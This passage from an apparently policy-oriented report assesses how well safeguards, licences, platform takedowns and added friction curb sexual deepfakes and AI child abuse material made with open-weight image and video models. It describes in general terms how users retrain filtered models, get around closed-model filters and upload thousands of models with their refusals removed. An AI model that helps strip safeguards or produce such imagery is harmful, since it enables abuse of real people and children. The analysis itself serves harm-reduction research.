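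The timing does not prove that Flux caused the increase, and the number of derivatives does not show how many images people made with them. Some people may have only remade old derivatives for a better model. Better quality still matters to the person depicted, because a more realistic picture is more likely to deceive viewers.

### Ten open-weight video models

Open-weight video models began to reach a similar level of realism in 2025. Kamachee and colleagues studied the ten most relevant families, choosing general-purpose video models from 2024 or later that had more than 10,000 downloads in a month on Hugging Face. In November 2025 they counted how often each family appeared in six Reddit forums (three of them for adult content), in collections of derivatives on Civitai and on a site that archives Civitai's models, and in videos posted on Civitai.

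They then compared each model's share of the adult results with its share of the other results. A ratio above 1 means that people used or discussed the model more for adult content than its general popularity would suggest. These are the ratios for five of the ten:

| Model family | Reddit posts | Derivatives | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 0.89 | no count |
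| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 |
| Mochi 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | no count |

The researchers name the first four as disproportionately used for adult content. The evidence is convincing only for Wan, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, whose ratios are above 1 on every measure. LTX-Video had more than twice its expected share of adult derivatives but only a small fraction of its expected share of adult posts and videos. Such large disagreements suggest that the individual ratios are not very reliable.

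Among the model families with a count, Wan accounted for 94% of the adult videos on Civitai and 91% of the other videos, so its share of adult videos there mostly reflects how widely people used it. The Reddit forums give stronger evidence that Wan particularly attracted people interested in pornography, since it had 40% of the results in the adult forums and 16% in the general ones.

Alibaba said in one sentence of Wan's technical report that it had scored all the training data for adult content and filtered out what was inappropriate. The company gave no details and did not answer the researchers' questions. Kamachee and colleagues conclude that the filtering does not appear to have been a strong safeguard.

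The filter may have let too much through, or it may have worked until users trained the model to produce adult content. The second explanation is plausible because Civitai hosts thousands of add-ons that make video models better at adult content. Usage counts cannot show which explanation is right, because either would result in many adult videos.

People could ignore Stable Diffusion 2 because an older model without the filter served them well enough, but Wan was the model most people on Civitai wanted to use. If Wan's filter did remove much of the adult material, the model's quality gave people a reason to work on restoring what was lost. A filter may therefore deter fewer people the better the model is compared with the alternatives.

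Mochi 1 supports the same conclusion. Its developer reported no measures against sexual deepfakes, yet people rarely used it for adult content. It accounted for 14% of the general derivatives and less than 1% of the adult ones. With only ten families to compare, and little information about what their developers did, we cannot separate the effect of safeguards from those of quality, cost and fashion.

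### What the Internet Watch Foundation has counted

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, can count the harm directly because it has legal permission to view and assess child sexual abuse material. In 2025 it assessed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse. Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews that this was 14% more than in 2024.

That modest rise is the net result of a large increase in videos and a smaller fall in still images. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, the number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. The Foundation's totals imply that still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600. Its analysts believe that some offenders switched from images to video as the technology improved. The Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) puts 65% of the AI-generated videos in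 the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the criminal videos not made with AI.

The number of still images has since risen again. Pandey (2026) reported in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* that the Foundation found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. This comparison appears to cover only still images, although some headlines described the 2026 figure as more than the previous year's total. With videos included, the total for 2025 was 8,029.

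The Foundation does not record which model produced an image, so none of these figures shows how much of the material came from open-weight models. It says the wider availability of open video models in 2025 "may also have contributed" to the rise in videos. The timing is consistent with this, and the Foundation's analysts saw offenders adopt the new models immediately. But closed video models improved in the same period, and the count depends on where the analysts search and what the public reports.

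AI-generated material is also becoming harder to recognise. The Foundation's experts can sometimes tell that an image is synthetic only because they know the victim and know the event never happened. As synthetic images become more realistic, analysts may mistake more of them for photographs and so undercount AI material. The Foundation also cannot see what people keep on their own machines or exchange through encrypted networks.

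American figures have similar limits. According to Kamachee and colleagues, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. Those reports also cover other uses of AI in the sexual exploitation of children, such as guides to grooming.

The Foundation's analysts have gathered better evidence about open models by observing offenders. *Harm without limits* describes open-source systems as "the tool of choice for offenders", who can run them privately and without moderation. In December 2025 the analysts examined a dark web forum and found 202 models on offer, some of which reproduced the likenesses of known abuse victims. People can make and trade such models because they have the weights of the original models.

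We can therefore be fairly confident that open-weight models are important to this kind of abuse, but we don't know whether they account for half of the images counted or nearly all of them. Apps that "undress" people in photographs make the open-weight share even harder to estimate. Kamachee and colleagues describe a supply chain in which derivatives of open-weight models power such apps, so a person may use an open-weight model without knowing it.

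Hannah Swirsky, the Foundation's head of policy, said companies must "build tools which cannot be abused this way", according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026). Judging by the experiments on filtering, no developer yet knows how to do that for a capable image generator whose weights anyone can download.

### Closed models with and without strict controls

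OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, four months before the first Stable Diffusion, and kept the weights private. It filtered adult content from the training data, had outsiders look for weaknesses, and blocked explicit prompts and celebrities' names. Another filter checked the generated images. Users had to register, and OpenAI could suspend them and could update the system when it found new problems.

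Researchers later found ways to get some adult content out of DALL-E 2, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people. They published this more than three years after DALL-E 2's release, when derivatives of Stable Diffusion were already well-known tools for that purpose.

The comparison favours closed models, but some of the abuse that did not happen on DALL-E 2 probably happened elsewhere. From August 2022, anyone who wanted to make sexual deepfakes could download Stable Diffusion and avoid OpenAI's controls. Those controls protected people from abuse through OpenAI's own service, but we cannot tell how much they reduced total abuse.

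Grok, a closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had a very different record. xAI deliberately allowed its video generator, Grok Imagine, to produce adult content. In late December 2025, people began using Grok's image editing on a large scale to make sexual images of others without their consent. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted 7,751 sexualised images in a single hour on 8 January 2026.

xAI could have filtered requests, checked the finished images, closed accounts or switched the feature off. It had every control that a developer gives up by releasing weights, but those controls prevent nothing unless the company uses them. An NBC News headline from the time, cited by Kamachee and colleagues, reported that Musk's social network X had limited some sexual deepfakes after a backlash but that Grok would still make the images. xAI could at least tighten its controls once the abuse became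 known, which Stability AI could not do for downloaded copies of Stable Diffusion.

A closed model with weak controls can also be easier to abuse than an open-weight one. The company runs the model on its own hardware, so users do not have to install anything or look for a modified version. For people with little skill or patience, Grok was probably easier to abuse than a downloaded model.

Oh counted the images Grok produced, but we cannot compare that number with one for open-weight models because nobody can count what people make on their own computers. The adult-content measure doesn't help much either. Kamachee and colleagues applied it to Grok Imagine's videos on Reddit in November 2025, the month before the mass misuse of Grok's image editing began, and got a ratio of 0.58, compared with 1.39 for Wan.

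Even so, some offenders avoided Grok. The Internet Watch Foundation's analysts saw people on dark-web forums warn one another against using cloud services such as Grok Imagine to make abuse material, and some forums banned members who tried. They feared that a company could log their requests and that someone could trace the activity to them. A closed service can therefore deter cautious offenders even when its filters are poor, but these offenders could use open-weight models instead.

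## Licences and hosting platforms after release

The developer of an open-weight model cannot suspend users as xAI could, but it can forbid harmful uses in the model's licence. It can also ask hosting sites to remove abusive derivatives.

### How a use-restricting licence works

Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, let people do almost anything with a model if they keep the legal notices. Use-restricting licences add a list of forbidden purposes. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes one family of these, the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), as allowing access and modification while restricting behaviour to prevent harm.

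Google wrote its own terms for its Gemma models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that these terms restricted the use of Gemma for pornography and required anyone who passed on the model or a derivative to include a copy of the terms. Google needed the second rule because it has no contact with people who get a derivative from someone else.

If someone breaks the licence terms, the developer can withdraw its permission and sue. But it first has to learn of the misuse, show that its model was involved, identify the person and find a court with power over them. If an anonymous person makes deepfakes at home, the developer will usually not find out, because it never sees the images. The woman in the images may see them, but she is not a party to the licence and would normally have to rely on other law.

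Kamachee and colleagues call such terms "effectively unenforceable" for an open-weight model. The nonprofit Partnership on AI is slightly more hopeful. Its *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with the code-hosting site GitHub, suggests that developers define harmful use clearly, state the consequences and consider requiring people to accept the terms before downloading the model. It also concedes that enforcement may be difficult. Requiring acceptance makes it harder for people to claim they didn't know the terms, but they can accept terms they don't intend to follow, and anyone who republishes the model elsewhere can drop the requirement.

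A licence probably has most influence on users who would have behaved well anyway, such as a company whose lawyers read the terms before its engineers use the model. Someone willing to risk prison for fraud is unlikely to worry about breaching a licence. Commercial "undressing" apps are a possible exception. Their operators need customers and cannot hide completely, so a developer might be able to trace and sue them.

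### Whether anyone has enforced one

There appears to be no public case of a developer suing somebody for using an open-weight model to make deepfakes, commit fraud or attack computers. In May 2025, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* described licence clauses that forbid such uses as neither standardised nor tested in court.

404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* reports that a co-founder of Hugging Face, a hosting platform, removed a model partly because making models for "political purposes" broke the terms of separate software underlying it. The co-founder also cited Hugging Face's own rule against impersonation without consent. Similar models of Joe Biden, then the US president, stayed up, so the enforcement was selective, and the developer of the software may have had no part in it. Still, the case suggests that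 a licence can be useful in practice because a platform can cite a breach as a reason to remove a model without anyone going to court.

Developers have wavered over whether such clauses are worth having. Stability AI first released Stable Diffusion with use restrictions, switched to an open-source licence and then went back to restricting use. DeepSeek restricted the use of its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that licences with acceptable-use policies were gaining a larger share of downloads, mainly at the expense of licences without them. However, *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, September 2026) reported that Google and Meta had both switched to Apache 2.0, which forbids no particular use. The change probably makes little difference to abuse, because the right the companies gave up was hard to exercise. But they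 can no longer cite a breach of the licence when they ask a platform to remove an abusive derivative of a model released under Apache 2.0.

### How quickly the restrictions disappear

People can comply with a licence only if they know about it. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the public record still shows a restriction after others modify a model and publish the result.

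The researchers collected the records of 2,142,823 models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and identified 1,033,781 links between a model and another made from it. Among the original models, 1,916 had licences that restricted harmful uses. The researchers traced 133,812 descendants of these models through up to ten steps of derivation and used a program to check each licence for such restrictions. The program was right about 95% of the time on 200 licences that a person and a language model had both judged.

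The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps and approached zero. Llama, Mistral and Qwen models followed broadly the same pattern.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether an outsider could tell from the public record which terms applied to each descendant, including terms that restricted nothing. This was possible for 38% of the descendants one step from the original. The share was above half at some of the next few steps, but fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. The researchers call the depth at which it drops below 20% the "governance horizon", and put it at seven steps.

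Few people use models that far from the original. *Economies of Open Intelligence* attributes only 7% of downloads to models that had gone through two or more rounds of derivation. The licence information lost in the first round therefore matters more than what is lost in later rounds. More often than not, a business that adopts a model derived directly from a restricted one will be unable to tell from the public record how it may use that model.

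A derivative keeps most of the original model's abilities because it is made from the same weights, but the licence is separate text that the publisher must add again, and many do not. Merging creates a further difficulty when one parent model has use restrictions and another has none. Of these merged models, 6.6% had a permissive licence, compared with 4.5% when all the parents had restrictions. The gap is small, and differences in the models' ages may partly explain it.

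For comparison, Xu and colleagues looked at PyPI, the main public library of software for the Python programming language, where programs list the packages they depend on in machine-readable form. They began with packages under the GPL, a licence that requires people who distribute modified versions to share their source code. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average strictness of the licences fell from 1 to 0.42 after two steps, then levelled off. The researchers conclude that restrictions disappear because of how people derive models, not because of openness itself. The comparison is rather loose, since the GPL is meant to make people share code, not to prevent harm, and a program that depends on a package is not a modified copy of it.

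Restrictions also disappear when people build models into applications. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that licences written for machine learning, some of which prohibit uses such as surveillance, survived that step in only 4.2% of cases.

Hugging Face could improve its licence records. Xu and colleagues simulated a rule under which a model with no stated licence inherits the terms of the models it came from. The horizon did not move until the rule covered at least half of the unlabelled models, because many of them had no ancestor with a stated licence. Requiring a licence for every model, and assuming restrictions where no earlier terms existed, worked better. When this second rule covered three quarters of the unlabelled models, the horizon moved from seven steps to an average of about twenty.

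These figures describe only public records. A restriction may still be legally binding after it disappears from a model's page, and some visible restrictions may be unenforceable. The study also did not measure whether people followed the terms they could see, so better records would mainly help those who want to comply.

### A condition for companies that can be found

Z.AI took a different approach with GLM-5.3. According to an analysis titled *GLM-5.3*, the model's licence follows the MIT licence almost word for word and adds a single condition. It therefore does not forbid harmful uses, and adapting the model for cyberattacks does not in itself breach it.

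The added condition applies to companies that sell access to the model as a service, or the ability to train it further, if they and their affiliates have revenue of more than $10 billion in any twelve months. These companies must pass a security review by Z.AI before using the model commercially. The condition exempts companies that build the model into a particular feature of their own product, or that only relay requests to a model hosted by someone else.

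Companies of that size have good reason to obey. They advertise what they sell, so Z.AI can easily find out that they offer the model, and a lawsuit could cost them a great deal. They can also screen requests and suspend customers. A review could check whether they do, but Z.AI decides the review's scope and method, and outsiders cannot tell from the licence whether it would cover abusive customers.

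But the people most likely to cause harm can easily avoid the condition. They can run the model themselves or use a small hosting company that asks few questions, since neither has $10 billion in revenue. They can also use the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, which has an ordinary MIT licence. By 2 September people had downloaded it almost five times as often as the full model. Brand and Lambert add that the licence does not define "affiliates", which may put off some legitimate users.

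Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 also targets large providers. According to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, companies that offer the model as a service and earn more than $20 million a year must negotiate a separate agreement. The reported terms are commercial, but Moonshot could also use the negotiations to ask for safeguards. The licence's threshold is far lower, so it covers many more of the companies through which people might use the model.

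### How makers of deepfake software saw their own power

Before Stable Diffusion came out, software developers were already discussing how much control they had. In a 2022 study, Widder and colleagues interviewed participants in an open-source deepfake project about the ethics of their work. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) summarises the results. The community was aware of the ethical problems, but strict rules could lead people to copy the project and continue it beyond the original developers' control. The developers also found it hard to reconcile open-source principles with their sense of responsibility.

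On this view, a developer who is too strict loses what influence it has. Something similar happened to Stability AI when it filtered Stable Diffusion 2 and many users stayed with version 1. But interviews can only show what people believed about their power, and this view was convenient for anyone who wanted to keep working on the project. A copy also needs maintainers, and if few people are willing to do that work, a strict rule may slow the software's development even though it cannot stop it.

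Hosting platforms have treated makers as having choices of their own, even though makers do not decide what users do. GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy, which covers tools for creating sexual imagery without consent, lists what the company may consider in judging a project. The list includes the makers' decisions about how to configure and market the project, which sites to link to and what kind of support to give. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes how GitHub quickly disabled one such project after users complained but treated another, which swapped faces, differently.

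### Civitai's ban and the copies that came back

According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, Civitai first stopped people earning money from content that showed real people and made that content harder to find. Then, in May 2025, it banned models designed to reproduce a real person's likeness. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited new rules in the United States and Europe and pressure from payment processors, which handle card payments. Civitai did not attribute the ban to the developers whose models people had adapted.

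Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it removed their models. During the delay, users organised on the chat service Discord to save what they could. By July more than 5,000 of the banned models were on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

Hawkins and colleagues had earlier counted 34,439 derivatives on Civitai that depicted celebrities. If the 5,000 came from roughly the same set, about one in seven reappeared on Hugging Face within a couple of months. That fraction may understate how many survived, because people probably saved the popular ones first and may have put others elsewhere. Kamachee and colleagues found a website that archives Civitai's models to evade moderation. If Civitai had removed the models without notice, fewer would have survived, but people who had made harmless ones would have lost their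 work.

Meanwhile, other sites were becoming stricter. In July 2025 Tensor.Art, another host of image models, announced "temporary" restrictions on pornographic content and depictions of celebrities, again because of payment processors. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that people who made models for such content were running out of easy places to put them. Payment firms can pressure only sites that need their services, and their pressure also affects lawful pornography that harms nobody.

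### What Hugging Face forbids and what it hosts

The re-uploaded models were now on a platform with strict rules. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* presents consent as central to the company's rules on how content represents people. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an outside record of the rules, people must take steps to reduce the risk of misuse before uploading anything that could produce child sexual exploitation material. Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts, and clear violations are "subject to immediate action" under the policy.

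In practice Hugging Face has been slower to act. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found the models of real people still available more than a week after 404 Media had reported them. Hugging Face removed some tools for making sexual deepfakes after press investigations in 2025, but it still hosted many others in June 2026, according to Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*. At that time neither the United States nor the United Kingdom explicitly banned distributing such tools, although the UK had passed a law that was not yet in effect.

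Hugging Face also lets visitors run a model in their browser, without downloading it, through a feature called Spaces. These requests go through the platform, so it has many of the controls that a closed model's developer has. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, audited image tools in Spaces in July 2026. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, reports that seven of the nine leading tools would undress a woman on a plain request. Only 3% of the audited Spaces checked the images they produced.

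AI Forensics also put up its own image-editing tool, which recorded requests but produced no pictures. The tool was not advertised for adult use. In one week people submitted 1,081 requests, of which 73% were sexual, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. About one in fifteen of the sexual requests targeted a minor, or roughly 50 in the week. The tool was on a public website, so filters there would have stopped at least some of these requests.

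Hugging Face faces a harder decision about language models with their safeguards removed. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for Transformer, reports that in July 2026 the platform hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. Many were still there in November. The platform's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but a model whose refusals have been removed was not necessarily designed for those purposes.

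Hugging Face has acted at least once, in early October, when it took down a derivative model that its uploader had openly advertised for cyberattacks. The same uploader's other models with weakened safeguards stayed on the site, as did models that other people advertised for attacks. Hugging Face did not answer when Transformer asked why it had removed that model and left the others.

Under a stricter reading of the policy, the platform could apply it to any derivative advertised for attacks without deciding what to do about the thousands of others. Uploaders would respond by writing blander descriptions, as many seem to have done with models of real people on Civitai. The stricter reading would still help a little, because casual users cannot easily find a model whose description hides its purpose.

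### What a takedown achieves

Anyone who downloaded a derivative before a takedown can upload it again, so the results depend largely on how quickly the platform acts. Suppose that a derivative returns to the same platform a fixed time after each removal. The share of the time that people can find it there is then:

time until removal ÷ (time until removal + time until it returns)

In a hypothetical case where someone uploads the derivative again two weeks after each removal, it is available 7% of the time if the platform takes a day to remove it, and 68% of the time if removal takes 30 days. A platform can also lengthen the delay before the next upload by suspending people who keep uploading banned models. Exact copies are easy to recognise automatically, so Hugging Face could have blocked many of the Civitai files if the two companies had shared a list, though anyone could get around such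 a block by altering the files slightly.

The calculation covers a single platform. If another site permanently hosts the same derivative, a takedown on the first site affects only people who don't know about the other copy. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted in Transformer's article that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but saw a difference between that and offering the results to everybody on a large public site. Most of the benefit of a takedown therefore comes from deterring casual users.

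Nobody appears to have measured that benefit directly. A researcher would have to compare total downloads across all sites before and after a ban or, better, the number of abusive images. We know from the more than 5,000 re-uploads that the ban was incomplete, but we do not know how many of Civitai's former visitors followed the models to Hugging Face and how many gave up.

### Who holds which lever

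| Lever | Who holds it | Whom it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Licence terms | The developer | Companies, and people who want to comply |
| Removing derivatives, suspending uploaders | The hosting platform | People looking for derivatives on that platform |
| Filtering requests to models that run on the platform | The hosting platform | Everyone who uses them there |
| Refusing to handle payments | Payment firms | Sites and apps that charge money |

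The developer controls only the licence, the measure that least affects people who intend harm. Partnership on AI similarly assigns hosting services the job of moderating models tailored to abuse. It also warns that, with so many parties involved, some responsibilities can end up with no one.

A developer can still watch for abusive derivatives and report them. Hugging Face makes some derivatives easy to find, because a model's page links to those whose uploaders have named the original. One copy of the page for *GLM-5.3* listed 3 versions that people had trained further and 37 that they had compressed. Someone uploading an abusive derivative can leave out the original's name, so the developer would have to search beyond those links. The platform decides what happens to a derivative that the developer reports.

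Nvidia may become an exception. It releases open-weight models, and its purchase of Hugging Face would give it the platform's control over hosted models, both its own and other developers'.

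## Who is put off by added effort

Safeguards and takedowns that determined people can get round still prevent harm if enough other people give up. How many give up depends on what they want, what they know how to do and what alternatives they have. Several teams have interviewed or surveyed people who make sexual deepfakes. People who defend adding friction have turned to studies of online piracy for evidence of how people respond when something gets harder.

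### Skilled makers of sexual images

For *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation*, Mink, Qin and Redmiles (2026) interviewed 28 adults who make sexual content with AI. They recruited participants between April and August 2025, largely from an online community whose rules forbade non-consensual content. Even so, three participants disclosed that they had made sexual images of real people without consent.

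Many of the participants had technical skills. Eleven had programmed before and eight worked in the technology industry, though only three had formal education in AI. Twenty-two mainly made pictures or video, and sixteen had assembled their own systems for making images, which takes more work than using a finished app.

For some of them, the difficulty was part of the appeal. One went looking for such communities after getting annoyed with ChatGPT's filters. Another, who finds ways around the safeguards of closed models, picks whichever model other people are struggling with most. A third, one of the three who had made images without consent, enjoyed making things that others had struggled to make. A stronger safeguard may attract people like these, and they often teach others what they learn. One moderator said that some members arrive knowing "absolutely nothing" and come to learn how it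 is done.

The motives for making non-consensual images included boredom, status in a community and money. One of the three participants who made them had adapted a model to reproduce a stranger's likeness for a client, using photographs the client supplied, and never asked what the client did with it. People without the skill to do this can therefore pay someone else to do it, although two other participants said they had refused such requests.

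Mink and colleagues conclude that taking away easy tools works less well on people with these skills than on less savvy offenders. They are more hopeful about the norms of online communities, and saw small signs during the study that these might help. One of the three offenders took back the admission when the interviewer asked about personal boundaries, and a moderator expanded a community's rules against non-consensual content after an interview.

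The sample leans towards enthusiasts, some of whom spend hours a day on their hobby, and three offenders are too few to show what share of all offenders are skilled. Flynn et al. (2025), in *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, interviewed ten perpetrators and fifteen victims in Australia and stressed how easy the images are to make. According to Monash Lens' *Inside the minds of deepfake abusers*, participants commonly played down the harm in their own case, even when they accepted that the same behaviour could be a problem elsewhere. Mink and colleagues note that motives in the Australian study included curiosity and bonding with peers. Someone who is merely curious probably has less reason to persist than someone with a paying client, but neither team tested this.

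### Teenagers and finished apps

Kamachee and colleagues argue for friction partly because many offenders are minors with little skill. Surveys confirm that teenagers make sexual deepfakes, but their estimates of how many do so vary enormously. Thorn's *1 in 8 teens know someone targeted by deepfake nudes* puts the figure at 2%, based on a survey of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20. Common Sense Media's *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes*, which uses a nationally representative sample of 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17, reports that 8% had made AI sexual content in general, with boys nearly three times as likely as girls to have done so. Fowler's *New research finds teens are making sexual deepfakes of people they know* adds that the deepfakes often involved friends, exes and classmates. According to The Jerusalem Post, Chad Steel of George Mason University surveyed 557 American teenagers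 and found that 55% had created at least one "nudified" image.

Some of the gap comes from differences in the questions. AI sexual content may show invented people, and a "nudified" image may show the teenager who made it. Those differences hardly seem enough to explain a range from 2% to 55%, so the true figure is unclear. Even 2% would mean 20 pupils in a school of 1,000. Adults do it too. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey of more than 7,000 people in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, in which 3.2% said they had created, shared or threatened to share sexual deepfakes.

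How teenagers get their tools matters more for judging safeguards. Among the young people in Thorn's survey who had made deepfakes of others, 71% had found the technology on social media and 53% through a search engine, according to Education Week (2025). Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) also mentions app stores. The percentages come from only about two dozen people, but they suggest that a typical teenage offender uses a finished app and never handles a model's weights directly.

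A safeguard in the weights therefore affects such a teenager mainly through whoever built the app, who has the skill to remove it and may earn money from every user. Removing the app from app stores and search results would affect the teenager much more. The youth and inexperience of many offenders are a stronger argument for acting against apps and derivatives than for safeguards in the weights, although those safeguards may still reduce the number of apps or lower their quality.

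There is also some evidence of what happened as sexual deepfakes became easier to make. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the forum 4chan, reports that only a few skilled people could once make them, and that they mostly targeted female celebrities. It found that non-celebrities now made up 56% of the targets on the forum, and 60% in videos. One would expect this if the difficulty had held back people who wanted images of somebody they knew. This is only weak evidence that the lower effort caused the change, because the pictures also became more convincing in those years, and 4chan's users are not typical.

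### What the piracy studies found

Kamachee and colleagues cite research on piracy as evidence that obstacles work even when people can get round them. For example, they say that removing links to pirated content from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%. They took this figure from a 2023 policy memo by the economist Michael Smith for the Hudson Institute. The memo summarises other people's studies and several of Smith's own, and gives the increase as "more than 14 percent". The 11% and the 14% appear to be two reports of the same estimate for electronic books.

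That estimate comes from *Can Private Copyright Protection Be Effective?* (Reimers 2016). Publishers had paid a company to look for pirated copies of particular books and get the links removed. Reimers used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in a book's sales after it gained this protection with the change in other books' sales over the same period. Sales of protected e-books rose by more than 14%, mostly because the protection stopped casual copying rather than professional piracy.

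*Internet piracy and book sales*, a later experiment, was less conclusive. The researchers grouped comparable titles from several publishers and chose at random which half to protect. Pirated copies of the protected books became harder to find, but the effect on sales was too small to distinguish from zero with so few books. Good e-Reader reports that the estimate rose to about 9% when the researchers combined their data with the results of earlier studies, so the 9% does not independently confirm those studies.

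The evidence on search engines is stronger. Sivan, Smith and Telang, in *Do Search Engines Influence Media Piracy?*, built their own search engine and randomly varied how prominently it displayed pirate links to people looking for a film. TorrentFreak's *Search engines can diminish online piracy, research finds* (2014) gives the results from an early version of the experiment:

| First page of results | Chose a legal option |
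|---|---|
| Ordinary mix | 80% |
| Mostly legal links | 94% |
| Mostly pirate links | 57% |

Participants in every group could find both legal and pirate links. Moving the pirate links off the first page was a very small obstacle, yet it cut the share who did not choose a legal option from 20% to 6%.

A larger test came from Britain, where courts ordered internet providers in 2012 to block The Pirate Bay, then one of the most popular pirate sites. Its users mostly moved to other pirate sites, and their use of legal services did not rise. In November 2013 the providers blocked 19 major video sites almost at once. People could still get round the blocks, but doing so had become a nuisance. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* found that people who had used those sites then increased their use of paid streaming by 12% on average. The increase was 3.5% among the lightest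 users of the blocked sites and 23.6% among the heaviest, which makes it more likely that the blocks were the cause.

### How far the comparison holds

Smith and the other researchers mostly measured how often people turned to legal films and books. Someone who gives up on pirating a film can rent it for a few dollars. Nobody can lawfully offer a sexual image of an unwilling classmate, so a person who wants one has to persist, settle for something else or go without. Lawful pornography may satisfy some people, but one offender in the study by Mink and colleagues reported trying something new out of boredom with it. The lack of a substitute could make people who want such images more persistent than film pirates, but it could also make those acting on a whim more likely to drop the idea. The piracy studies cannot show which effect is larger.

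Pirates also have to search for each new film, so a search engine that hides pirate links hinders them every time. Someone who has downloaded an image model can use it for years without searching again. The comparison with piracy fits apps and hosted services better, because their users need access each time and lose it if the service closes.

Blocking one site in Britain did little because the others were just as convenient. A developer who acts alone to protect a model may achieve equally little while similar unprotected models are easy to find. Civitai's ban on models of real people had some of the same weakness, since thousands of the models soon reappeared on Hugging Face. If developers, hosting platforms, app stores and search engines acted together, they might have more effect, as the British block on 19 sites did.

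Publishers and film studios gain from every pirate who gives up, however many carry on. Similarly, each person who gives up on making a sexual deepfake may spare somebody from abuse. Putting some people off helps much less when a harm is so severe that the main aim is to prevent it from happening even once.

### When one success is enough

When several people attempt an attack independently, the chance that at least one succeeds rises with their number, just as it does with repeated attempts at a picture. Suppose that 20 people try and that a safeguard cuts each person's chance of success by 80%. With invented figures for two kinds of attacker, the results are:

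| Attackers | Each one's chance, before and after | Chance of at least one success, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Capable | 50%, then 10% | Almost 100%, then 88% |
| Unskilled | 1%, then 0.2% | 18%, then 4% |

The safeguard makes each member of the capable group much less likely to succeed, but it hardly reduces the risk from that group as a whole. It removes most of the risk from the unskilled group. Friction can therefore be valuable even when the potential harm is severe, if the people who might try are few and likely to fail anyway, and no skilled person does the hard part for them.

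*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how likely beginners are to fail at laboratory biology. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

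Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. The models often gave wrong answers on the most technical task, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

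The models may still have helped. People with AI got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps and succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%, a difference that could just about be chance). When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

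The conditions also differed from those of a real attack. The researchers made the work easier by supplying the laboratory and materials, but they stopped participants from studying outside the sessions. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The best open-weight models of late 2026 are very probably more capable than the closed models in the trial, so a repeat might produce a different result.

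Still, in mid-2025 a lack of practical skill held most novices back, even when they had capable models and no safety classifiers to block them. The developers had not created that barrier. It does not exist for sexual deepfakes, because the software does all the work that once required skill.

### Where friction should matter most

Nobody appears to have counted the offenders who gave up because of a safeguard, so any ranking of harms is a judgement. This one considers how many people are tempted, what skill they need and how much damage one success does:

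| Harm | People tempted | Skill they need | Damage from one success | Likely benefit of friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes of people the offender knows | Many | Very little with an app | Severe for the victim | Large, if the apps become harder to get |
| Abuse material made by committed offenders | Fewer | Some, or help from others | Severe for any child depicted | Smaller |
| Fraud | Fewer, who repeat the crime | Little technical skill | Usually limited, but it adds up | Small if the obstacle arises only once |
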